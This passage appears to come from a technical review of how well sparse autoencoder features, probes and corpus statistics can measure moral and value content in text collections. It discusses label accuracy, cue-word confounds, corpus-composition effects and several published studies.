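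In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people read a feature's label and chose which of two passages with similar meanings activated the feature. On average, they chose correctly for 43.67 of 50 features with labels from the best method, but for only 31.67 with labels from another method. Guessing would give 25. An auditor who wants to count praise of obedience needs this kind of test, with a passage that praises obedience paired with one that mocks it.

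Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, scored labels on four properties:

- *Clarity*: passages written from the label activate the feature more than random passages do.
- *Responsiveness*: in real text, the feature is more active on passages that contain the labelled concept.
- *Purity*: the feature's strong activations are all on that concept.
- *Faithfulness*: changing the feature's strength makes the model write more about the concept.

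One feature had the label "belt" but responded to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years' experience under her belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages mentioned belts, but clarity was low because a passage about trousers did not activate the feature.

Puri and colleagues scored the clarity of labels for 1,000 random features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. A score of 0 means that the feature responds no more to passages written from its label than to random ones. Labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, averaged 0.43 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.29 for one with about 65,000. The researchers' own labels averaged 0.57 and 0.46. Current language models would probably write better labels, since replacing the smallest labelling model with GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.39 to 0.61.

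### Features that miss similar text

A better label cannot fix a feature that responds to only some of the relevant text. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might be active on only a tenth of harmful requests, and its examples would not show this because they include only passages that activate it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, without its label, and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

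In an SAE with about a million features, most of the features tested did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of labels, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages does not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

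These figures may overstate how reliably features respond to rare values. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and those that often stopped responding when the surrounding text was cut short. Only about a fifth of the features they sampled from this SAE remained. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 in those with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

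One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one is active, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. A feature for moral condemnation might then respond to condemnation of theft and lying but not to condemnation of cruelty to animals, which has its own feature. An auditor who counted only the general feature would miss the condemnation of cruelty to animals. Labels may not help the auditor find the other features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features in one SAE that all had labels referring to coffee, but the labels were a poor guide to which terms would activate which feature.

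High sensitivity does not show that a label is right, either. The new passages are modeled on the feature's examples, so a feature that responds only to obeying parents can have perfect sensitivity even if its label, "obedience", is too broad.

Features can also miss more text in some languages than in others, which would distort comparisons. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions". At the deepest layer tested, these features missed 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic.

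At those rates, if 1,000 English and 1,000 Serbian Cyrillic documents had some property, the features would detect about 930 of the English ones and 650 of the Serbian ones. The gap may be smaller in an audit, because Karne recorded only the features active at the last token of each sentence. Choosing features by their response to English and Russian also put Serbian at a disadvantage.

### Features that follow a cue word

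Some labels name an idea when the feature mainly responds to a word. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the example of a feature labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" that consistently activated most strongly on the word "forever". Features can also respond to a word regardless of its meaning in context. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), between 18% and 33% of the features active on an ambiguous word were active for both of its senses, and an SAE with four times as many features did no better.

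*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the sparsity penalty can favour cue words. The argument is about reasoning, but it applies equally well to condemnation. Suppose an activation has a strength of 3 along a direction for the word "shameful". The rest of what makes the passage a condemnation varies from text to text, and has a strength of 0.3 along each of 100 other directions. The two parts are equally large, since √(100 × 0.3²) = 3.

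If all these directions are perpendicular and have length one, and λ = 1, the SAE loss is smallest when every strength falls by 0.5, or to zero if it started below 0.5. The strength for the cue, "shameful", falls to 2.5, and the other 100 strengths, which represent the rest of the condemnation, all become zero.

Ma and colleagues then tested features that looked like "reasoning" features because they were much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. They took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, counting small effects. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23% to 66%.

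They gave 248 of the remaining features to a language model, which looked for ordinary text that activated the feature and for paraphrased reasoning that did not. The model found counterexamples for every feature. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and it could find them even for a feature that is right 95% of the time.

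### Moral content, judgement or the word "morally"

The most direct test of "moral" labels comes from Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Researchers often look for the moral parts of a model with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which the model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". A part of the model that affects the answer could be responding to any of three things:

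- the moral content, here theft and a child's life;
- the judgement of conduct by any norm, including manners or prudence;
- the word "morally".

To tell these readings apart, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept a pair if at least four annotators chose the intended version as better and identified the intended kind of standard, and if the pair's moral ratings fit its category. This left 227 pairs.

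| Kind of pair | Number kept | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
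| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The annotators also rated, from 0 to 3, how much each difference was a moral matter. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the four other kinds of norm together averaged 0.2. Liga and colleagues wrote down their main hypotheses before running any model on the new pairs, then tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

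### One pair through the design

For example, each version of the phrase about the crying child appears in two prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Both prompts begin with two example sentences, which call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, so that the model is likely to continue with a judgement even without "morally".

The score for a prompt is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "right", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". For example, if the comforting version scored 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the mocking version scored 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, the model's preference for comforting would be 0.50 − (−0.40) = 0.90.

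For the SAE features, Liga and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each prompt. In an idealised form, the three readings predict different patterns:

| Prompt | Follows moral content | Follows any norm | Follows the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a crying child … is morally | on | on | on |
| Greeting the host … is morally | off | on | on |
| The harvest … is morally | off | off | on |
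| Comforting a crying child … is | on | on | off |

The first prompt alone is not enough to distinguish the three readings, and a labelling model that saw only such prompts would probably write "moral judgement" for all of them.

### What the features responded to

Liga and colleagues had 14 SAEs for seven of the models. In an earlier search, they had found between 37 and 222 features per SAE that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. On the new pairs, these features responded mostly to the word "morally". When the prompt ended in that word, they were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. Without it, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. The features were therefore more active on a descriptive phrase about a harvest that ended in "is morally" than on a moral phrase about a crying child that didn't.

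Other words at the end of the prompt had smaller effects. The features were about four fifths as active with "ethically", half as active with "socially" and a third as active with "logically". When the cue came at the start of the sentence, as "Morally speaking", the features were hardly more active than with no cue.

How Liga and colleagues searched for these features largely explains this. Their moral prompts ended in "is morally" and most of their neutral ones in "is typically", so a feature that detected the word "morally" would separate the two groups very well. They also found smaller sets of features by comparing moral prompts with other normative prompts that ended in the same words. In 11 of the 14 SAEs, those features were only 9% to 40% as active on descriptive pairs as on moral ones. Some features therefore follow moral content, but a comparison with neutral text can make them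 hard to pick out from features that detect words.

Reading features only at the last token also favours features that respond to the word "morally", because that is the last token. An auditor who counted activations over the whole sentence might find a feature for cruelty that is active at "mocking".

The SAEs also lost most of the difference between the two versions of a pair. If **d** is the difference between the activations for "comforting" and "mocking", and **d̂** is the difference between the rebuilt activations, the SAE captures

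R² = 1 − ‖**d** − **d̂**‖² / ‖**d**‖²

A perfect SAE would score 1, and one that rebuilt both versions identically would score 0. When the prompts ended in "morally", the average score was below zero in 13 of the 14 SAEs and 0.38 in the other. Without that word, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. A low overall reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has kept the difference between kindness and cruelty, because the activations for the two versions are nearly the same. On the original set of pairs, in the SAEs Liga and colleagues examined in detail, the difference made up 4% to 11% of an activation's squared length, while the reconstruction error made up 16% to 29%.

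### What the attention heads did

Liga and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the mocking version but replaced that head's output with its output from the comforting version. In the invented example, if this raises the score from −0.40 to −0.31, the head's effect is 0.09. If the effects of all heads, ignoring their signs, add up to 1.8, this head's share is 5%.

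The researchers had already picked ten heads in each model that seemed to be moral. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for the other norms when "morally" was present (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Disabling the heads removed about a fifth to a quarter of the preference on moral pairs, and slightly more on the other norms. It also removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in the ETHICS benchmark, while disabling random heads removed 1% to 3%.

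Even "normative judgement" may be too narrow a label for these heads. Liga and colleagues also wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is judged, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative ones. The results are less clear when a model expresses its judgement by choosing between options A and B, where the ten heads mattered more than every random set of ten in only about half of the models.

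The models nevertheless distinguished morality from manners. When completing "is a matter of", they gave the annotators' standard the highest probability of the five for 81% to 92% of the prompts. In eight smaller models, Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the direction that carried this information. This weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models, and affected the other pairs less or not at all.

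### Separable directions and selective ones

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They looked for a direction for each of the five moral foundations. For example, to get the direction for care, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios, such as ones that break only a social convention. They then used these directions to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

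In seven base models (models without instruction tuning), all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed significant separation, with an AUC above 0.55. AUC is the chance that a random post with the label scores higher than a random comparison post, so guessing gives 0.5. The largest gap was 0.71 standard deviations, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69 if both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread. Yu and colleagues report each result at the layer where the separation was largest, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

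Yu and colleagues then found the SAE features closest to each direction. GPT-5.1 labeled these features from the examples that activated them most strongly, and people checked the labels. Some features for care related to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Their main evidence that the features are morally relevant comes from steering, which means adding the features' directions to a model's activations. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with ten features together shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire more than steering with the full direction did.

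What activates a feature can differ from the feature's effect on what a model writes. Puri and colleagues compared four labelling methods. The method that scored highest on faithfulness, which they measure by steering, scored lowest on clarity. An auditor who counts features in text needs to know what activates them.

A direction can separate two kinds of text without being selective for either. Suppose a direction gives an average score of 1.0 to posts about harm, 0.9 to posts about bad manners and 0 to neutral posts, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. A random post about harm will score higher than a random post about bad manners roughly 57% of the time, enough to pass the 0.55 mark. But if an auditor labels the direction "harm" and counts every post that scores above 0.5, the count will include 89% of the posts about harm and 84% of those about bad manners.

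Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found this problem in real models in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of the act described was unrelated to the grammar, and human ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05). They also built a direction for grammar that reliably separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. Yet in Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' scores on the grammar direction and on a similar direction for morality were correlated at up to 0.75.

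The model's own ratings of grammar and economic value also reflected moral value. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. In a second set of sentences, its ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but only 0.24 with the real prices of the objects mentioned. Removing the moral direction corrected this.

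Closed models did not confuse morality with grammar, though some confused it with price. Cho and colleagues used averaged directions rather than SAE features, but a developer who filtered for good grammar with such a direction could remove well-written accounts of wrongdoing.

The moral foundations study and the cue-word study therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yu and colleagues show that models represent the foundations differently. Liga and colleagues also found that models distinguish moral matters from other norms, and they describe the two sets of results as compatible. The studies disagree more about how much the specifically moral part matters. When Liga and colleagues removed features chosen to separate moral from other normative pairs, the preference on moral pairs fell by 5% to 10% in four of ten SAEs without the cue, and in two of ten with it. These figures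 are hard to compare with the steering results, because steering strongly along a direction can have a large effect even if the model normally makes little use of that direction.

### The writer's attitude

Even if a feature labelled "cruelty to children" passed all of these tests, its count would measure how often passages in the corpus mention such cruelty, not how often passages endorse it.

Even if a feature is accurately labelled "condemnation", an auditor may not know whose condemnation it represents. The heads that Liga and colleagues studied help produce the reader model's own verdict on mocking a child. If a post says that mockery toughens children up, the model's activations might reflect the writer's approval, the model's tendency to call mockery wrong, or both. To separate them, a researcher would need pairs of sentences that keep the act the same and change the writer's attitude,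 such as "His father was right to mock him" and "His father was wrong to mock him", along with versions in which the writer quotes each opinion and rejects it. A feature for the writer's approval should be active on the first sentence but not when the writer quotes and rejects it.

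## Using features to describe and compare text collections

Auditors who use features to describe or compare text collections have the text, so they can check conclusions drawn from feature counts by reading some of the documents. Jiang and colleagues' toolkit uses features to generate hypotheses about what a collection contains or how it differs from another, then has a language model test each hypothesis on the documents.

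### From feature strengths to a list of differences

Jiang and colleagues take feature strengths from layer 50 of the reader model and record whether each feature is present anywhere in a document. If a feature for moral duty has strengths of 0, 0, 2.1, 0 and 0.4 over five tokens, its highest strength is 2.1, so it counts as present.

One method compares two collections by taking the share of documents in which a feature is present in each and subtracting one share from the other. If the feature is present in 180 of 1,000 documents in one collection and 120 of 1,000 in the other, the difference is 6 percentage points. To compare one collection with several others, the method subtracts the highest share among the others from that collection's share.

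The method takes up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring any below 3 points. A language model relabels these features using the documents being compared and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. In a separate step, a language model judges whether each document has each proposed property. In one comparison of answers to 1,000 prompts, Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 points more often than the closest of nine other models. That figure comes from the judge rather than feature counts, so the features only have to suggest the right property to test and don't have to measure its prevalence accurately.

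Jiang and colleagues tested the first part of this method on two kinds of data where they knew the answer. The first was 500 chatbot responses that GPT-4o rewrote in 13 tones, such as "casual". The second was a set of film descriptions from one genre, compared with 500 descriptions from other genres. They used the features to identify the tone or genre. GPT-5 scored the labels of the top five features 1 if they matched the true answer, 0.5 if they were related to it and 0 if they were unrelated. The average score was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres.

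These scores show that the features often help identify how two collections differ, but a simpler method did about as well. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the two collections and asked for the main difference, its answers scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres.

Some of the top features were also odd. In an earlier post about the project, Jiang and colleagues list the top three features for the "organized" tone. One is labeled as covering the Qt software framework and technology terms beginning with Q. The other two concern questions and answers, so the Qt feature may have activated on the letter Q in a question-and-answer layout.

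Genre and tone are also easier targets than values. A harder test would be to take 500 passages that praise obedience, have a language model rewrite them to condemn it, and check whether the top features reveal the change. The closest existing result is discouraging. When Jiang and colleagues grouped real tweets using only features with labels about sentiment or emotion, the groups did not match the tweets' own sentiment and emotion labels. Grouping by ordinary text embeddings failed too. The same method did separate positive from negative news paragraphs written by a language model, so success on artificial text may not carry over to real text.

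### What the method costs

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two others in which a language model reads matching documents, lists their differences, and then either summarises or clusters the lists. Here are the tokens each method processed:

| Comparison | SAE features | Model with summaries | Model with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
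| A fine-tuned model against the original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Answers with and without a special prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is largest in the first row because the feature strengths are reusable. The reader model processes each collection once, however many comparisons an analyst makes, while a language model has to process the documents again for each comparison. An auditor comparing only two corpora can expect a saving closer to the factor of two in the other rows. In those two-way comparisons, the features covered about as many of the distinctive responses as the language-model methods, or slightly fewer.

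Even so, this method takes too much computation to use on a whole pretraining corpus. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the computation of training it on that token, and this method runs only the first 50 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. Reading a corpus this way would therefore take about a fifth of the computation needed to train a model of that size on it. Auditors would have to work from a sample or use a much smaller reader model.

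### Features that occur together

Jiang and colleagues also look for pairs of features that appear in the same documents more often than chance would predict. Their measure is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If P(i) is the share of documents with feature *i*, and P(i, j) is the share with both *i* and *j*, then

NPMI = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 if two features always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and negative if they occur together less often than they would if independent. For example, if 40 of 1,000 comments have a feature for offensive language, 50 have a feature for religion and 25 have both, we would expect 0.04 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2 comments to have both if the features were independent. The actual overlap is 12.5 times that, so NPMI is log 12.5 / (−log 0.025), or about 0.68.

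NPMI is unreliable for rare features. If two features each appear in only one document, and it is the same document, their NPMI is 1. Jiang and colleagues therefore leave out features with low frequencies (and very high ones), but this can also remove features for values that few documents express.

An SAE with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs of features. To find the surprising ones, Jiang and colleagues keep pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have dissimilar meanings, which excludes pairs such as "dog" and "pet". Because this step relies on the labels, two features that respond to the same word will look like a surprising pair if one is mislabeled. Jiang and colleagues filter out many of these cases and recommend that a person read the documents behind the remaining pairs.

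The method was tested on 990 real texts from the Pile mixed with ten artificial ones. The artificial texts were of three kinds: Croatian text full of emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The method found feature pairs that matched all the planted patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked for up to ten correlations, found the patterns only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the texts.

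In a larger version of the test, they divided 10,000 texts into ten batches and counted the batches in which Gemini found each pattern:

| Planted pattern | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

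The comparison favours features somewhat, because Gemini could name only ten correlations per batch while the feature method could return a much longer list. Jiang and colleagues also knew what to look for, and counted a pair as a match if its labels contained certain keywords. For economics and conservative views, one label had to contain a word such as "economic" or "business" and the other a string such as "communis", "free" or "libert". An essay against free markets could easily activate the same pair as an essay in favour of them. The test therefore shows that features can reveal a rare combination of subjects, but not that they can reveal which side the texts take.

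The same limitation affects the result on internet comments from the CivilComments dataset, where features for offensive language tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion. A language model read the comments and confirmed most of these links. But the pair "offensive language" and "race" could come from comments that insult a racial group, swear at racists, or quote an insult to complain about it. NPMI doesn't measure the proportion of each, which an auditor needs to know.

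NPMI is also symmetric, so it does not distinguish "most offensive comments mention religion" from "most comments about religion are offensive". In the invented example, 25 of the 40 offensive comments mention religion, while 25 of the 50 comments on religion are offensive. The difference can be much larger in real data. For example, Gemini proposed a correlation in CivilComments between environmental issues and scepticism about the scientific consensus. The NPMI was 0.64, based on a language model's reading of 1,000 comments. About 60% of the sceptical comments were about the environment, but only 15% of the comments about the environment were sceptical.

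That proposal is also closer to value content than a pair such as "offensive language" and "religion", because it includes an attitude. Many of Gemini's other proposals also included attitudes, such as criticism of government spending or defence of traditional values. A language model that reads whole comments can describe the positions they express, which may matter more to an auditor than finding every unusual pair.

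### Missing features

Jiang and colleagues used an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. It has 65,536 features, but they found labels for only 61,521, so 4,015 (about 6%) were missing. They suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features".

Leaving out such features is sensible in a product that lets people steer a model, since somebody could use them to make it write abuse. In an audit of values, it hides what the auditor most needs to see. If the SAE had a feature for contempt towards disabled people and its makers removed it, the feature's count will be missing for every corpus. The feature then cannot appear among the largest differences between two corpora, so an auditor who browses those differences will see nothing wrong.

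The removal was incomplete, since Jiang and colleagues still found features for offensive language. This could make the gap harder to notice, because an auditor who sees some of these features might assume that the SAE covers the whole subject.

Auditors can test for such gaps by planting examples. They could add 50 texts that express contempt for disabled people to an ordinary sample and check whether any features become more frequent. If none do, auditors cannot use the SAE to conclude that the corpus contains no such contempt. This test would also reveal unintentional gaps. For example, Jiang and colleagues' SAE learned its features from a million chatbot conversations, which may contain few sermons, court judgments or nineteenth-century novels.

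### Detecting a known value

An auditor who already knows which value to look for can use a *probe*, which is simpler than an SAE. A probe is a small classifier trained directly on a model's activations, using examples with known answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a tweet is happy.

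For the SAE version, they trained a classifier on only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The alternatives were five standard types of classifier trained on the full activations. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set and tested it on separate examples. They did this both with and without the SAE classifiers among the candidates. If features helped, including the SAE classifiers should have improved the results.

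With plenty of examples, the procedure chose an SAE version for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Features also gave no overall advantage when examples were few, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some of the answers were wrong, which are the conditions an auditor of values would face.

Features also performed worse on unfamiliar text. One that responded to the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of them. It was not active on the French phrase.

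These tests used the activation at the last token, whereas Jiang and colleagues take each feature's maximum over the document. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried using the maximum on 60 of the tasks, the SAE version's win rate rose from 2.2% in the original setup to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When they added probes that could also draw on every token, the SAE version's win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of its apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

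Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Among eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, they found that later designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues' later work is more favourable to features. When they searched six collections of 10,000 texts for properties such as tone or reasoning style, features matched or beat several kinds of text embedding, but the study did not compare features with probes.

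One example from those searches is encouraging for auditing values. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned a text that was itself stuck in one. Distinguishing text that condemns something from text about condemnation is a similar problem, but it is harder because condemnation is less visible on the surface than repetition.

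Features can also help when human labels are unreliable. One of the 113 tasks was to detect ungrammatical sentences, and the combined vote of three language models differed from the official labels on about a quarter of them. On those disputed sentences, a single feature matched the language models' vote more often than the ordinary probe did, because the probe had learned the errors in the official labels. Human coders often disagree about values, so a feature that doesn't depend heavily on their labels could help an auditor find passages worth coding again.

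If an auditor can define a value in advance, however, the best use of labelled passages is to train a probe or test a language-model classifier. Trying features as well takes little extra effort, but they are not a substitute for either method.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The usual reply is that features help auditors discover properties they never thought to look for, whereas a probe for praise of obedience can find only that. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree. They note that researchers can also inspect the texts that most strongly activate a probe, but that a probe combines everything relevant into one score, while an SAE can separate several independent patterns.

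The best example comes from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the responses, a pattern that Gemini did not report. When they read the examples, they found that many mathematical answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the data. Tulu 3 had learned to use this sentence and sometimes included it in answers about programming.

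An auditor who trusted the feature labels might have reported that the training data associates mathematics with hope. The features were useful because they led someone to read the examples, and after that a keyword search was enough to count how often the sentence appeared.

Discovery also turns up many differences that don't matter. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a feature that mostly responded to full stops and other punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. When an auditor compares two web corpora, such formatting differences could easily fill the top-ranked results.

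Small differences need particular care. Jiang and colleagues count a hypothesis as valid if the judge finds a difference of more than 1 percentage point. Suppose two models each have some property in 20% of 1,000 responses. If the samples are independent, the difference between them will have a standard error of

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points, so a difference of 1 point could easily be luck. (The noise is probably somewhat smaller here because the models answered the same prompts.) The 46-point difference for Grok-4 is safe, but one of the differences closest to a value is not. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave disingenuous or sarcastic agreement only 1.2 points more often than the next model. The judge also checked each hypothesis on the same responses that had suggested it, which favours patterns peculiar to that sample. Auditors should look for differences in one half of the documents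 and measure them in the other.

### Goodfire's split-half check

Goodfire's viewer for preference data includes a check of this kind. Preference data, which developers use after pretraining, contains two responses to each prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". A web corpus has no such labels of approval. The viewer groups prompts by topic and features by similarity, then calculates how much more active each group of features is on the chosen responses than on the rejected ones.

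Some topics have large differences on most features, and some features have large differences on most topics. The viewer subtracts the topic's average and the feature's average to show what is specific to their combination. For example, suppose caution features are 0.55 stronger in the chosen responses on medical topics. If the average difference is 0.30 for caution features across all topics and 0.10 for medical topics across all features, the viewer shows the remaining 0.15.

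To check a difference, the viewer splits the data in half, recalculates the difference in each half and marks whether the two have the same sign. By default, it shows only combinations that pass. This filter is useful but weak, because two independent halves of pure noise have the same sign half the time, so about 500 of 1,000 combinations with no real difference would pass. The viewer also sets minimum group sizes and displays a warning that its measure of how far a result stands above the noise is too high to use as a formal significance test.

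Splitting the data at random helps rule out some chance results, but it can't detect an error that affects both halves, because it doesn't change the make-up of the data. If annotators tended to choose longer responses, features common in long responses would appear to reflect their preferences in both halves.

### When the make-up of a corpus changes

The make-up of a collection can produce the appearance of a change in values. Suppose two corpora contain only sermons and forum posts, and a feature for praise of obedience is active at the same rate within each kind of text:

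| | Share of corpus A | Share of corpus B | Feature active in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sermons | 10% | 30% | 20% of documents |
| Forum posts | 90% | 70% | 1% of documents |
| Feature active overall | 2.9% | 6.7% | |

The overall rate more than doubles, although neither preachers nor forum users write any differently. If the feature is accurate, corpus B contains more praise of obedience, and an auditor who wants to know what a model will be trained on should report that. But the auditor should not conclude that people had come to value obedience more.

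But suppose that no document in either corpus praises obedience, and the feature activates by mistake on words such as "duty" and "servant", which are common in sermons. The counts would be the same, but the reported difference in values would be false.

Document length can have the same effect when a document is counted as containing a feature if the feature is active on even one token. If a feature has a 1% chance of activating by mistake in every 100 tokens, it will be wrongly counted in 1% of 100-token documents and about 18% of 2,000-token documents. Almost every feature would then seem far more common in a corpus of long articles than in a corpus of short posts.

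Researchers had the same problem with Google Books, a collection of millions of scanned books. Google publishes how often words and short phrases appear in these books each year. *Increases in Individualistic Words and Phrases in American Books, 1960–2008* (Twenge, Campbell and Gentile, 2012) found that words such as "unique" and phrases such as "I am special" had become more common, and concluded that the language of American books had become more focused on the self.

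In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) questioned most conclusions of this kind. They measured how much each word contributed to the difference between one decade and another. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the opening and closing parentheses contributed most. "Data", "model" and "percent" also rose, and capitalized "Figure" overtook "figure" in the 1960s. This is probably because the collection came mostly from university libraries and contained more and more scientific writing.

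This change could produce false conclusions about culture. An earlier study found that mentions of later years faded faster than mentions of earlier ones, and took this as a sign that society was forgetting the past more quickly. Pechenick and colleagues note that scientists put years in their citations and mostly cite recent work. Mentions of successive years reached ever higher peaks in the full collection, but not in a later version of its fiction section.

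The labels on the sections were not reliable either. In Google's first "fiction" collection, "patients" and "therapy" were among the words whose frequency rose most between the 1950s and the 1980s, because the collection included medical journals. The second version was much cleaner, but it counted each book once, regardless of how many people read it, so a single author could still distort it. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and for most of the Second World War "Lanny" was more frequent in it than "Hitler".

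### The dispute over cognitive distortions

Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) took some of these problems into account in a later study, *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, but still had difficulties. They counted 241 phrases that they took as signs of the distorted thinking associated with depression, such as "everyone thinks" and "I am a". In American books, these phrases became less common for most of the twentieth century, reached a low in 1978 and then rose to well above earlier levels. The researchers suggested that society may have shifted towards such thinking.

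Bollen and colleagues count the phrase "I am a" as a sign that people are labeling themselves harshly, whatever word comes next, so "I am a loser" and "I am a dentist" have the same effect on the total. A feature with too broad a label has the same weakness.

As a null comparison, they drew 10,000 random sets of 241 phrases with the same lengths and the same tilt towards recent books. The recent rise in their own phrases was well above that in the random sets. They also argued that more technical writing should have made personal phrases rarer, but the phrases had become more common.

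Schmidt, the historian who had checked Da's re-analyses, objected within days. A blog post by Benzon (2021) quotes Schmidt's remark that Google's new 2020 version of the collection seemed "basically undocumented". Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) then published a letter, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*. According to Bollen and colleagues' *Reply to Schmidt et al* (2021), the letter attributed the surge to a growing share of fiction since 2000 and showed that words more typical of fiction had risen more.

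Bollen and colleagues agreed that their phrases were about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they calculated that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they observed. They also subtracted the fiction collection from the full one and got nearly the same curve.

This is a good answer to the claim about fiction, but it doesn't rule out other changes in the collection. Subtracting fiction leaves memoirs, self-help books and popular psychology, which are also full of phrases such as "I am a". The random phrases don't rule out such changes either, because Bollen and colleagues matched them for length and date but not for the kinds of book they occur in. A stricter comparison would use harmless phrases that are equally typical of personal writing, such as "I was in" or "everyone went".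 If those rose just as much, the surge would be evidence of a change in the collection rather than in distorted thinking.

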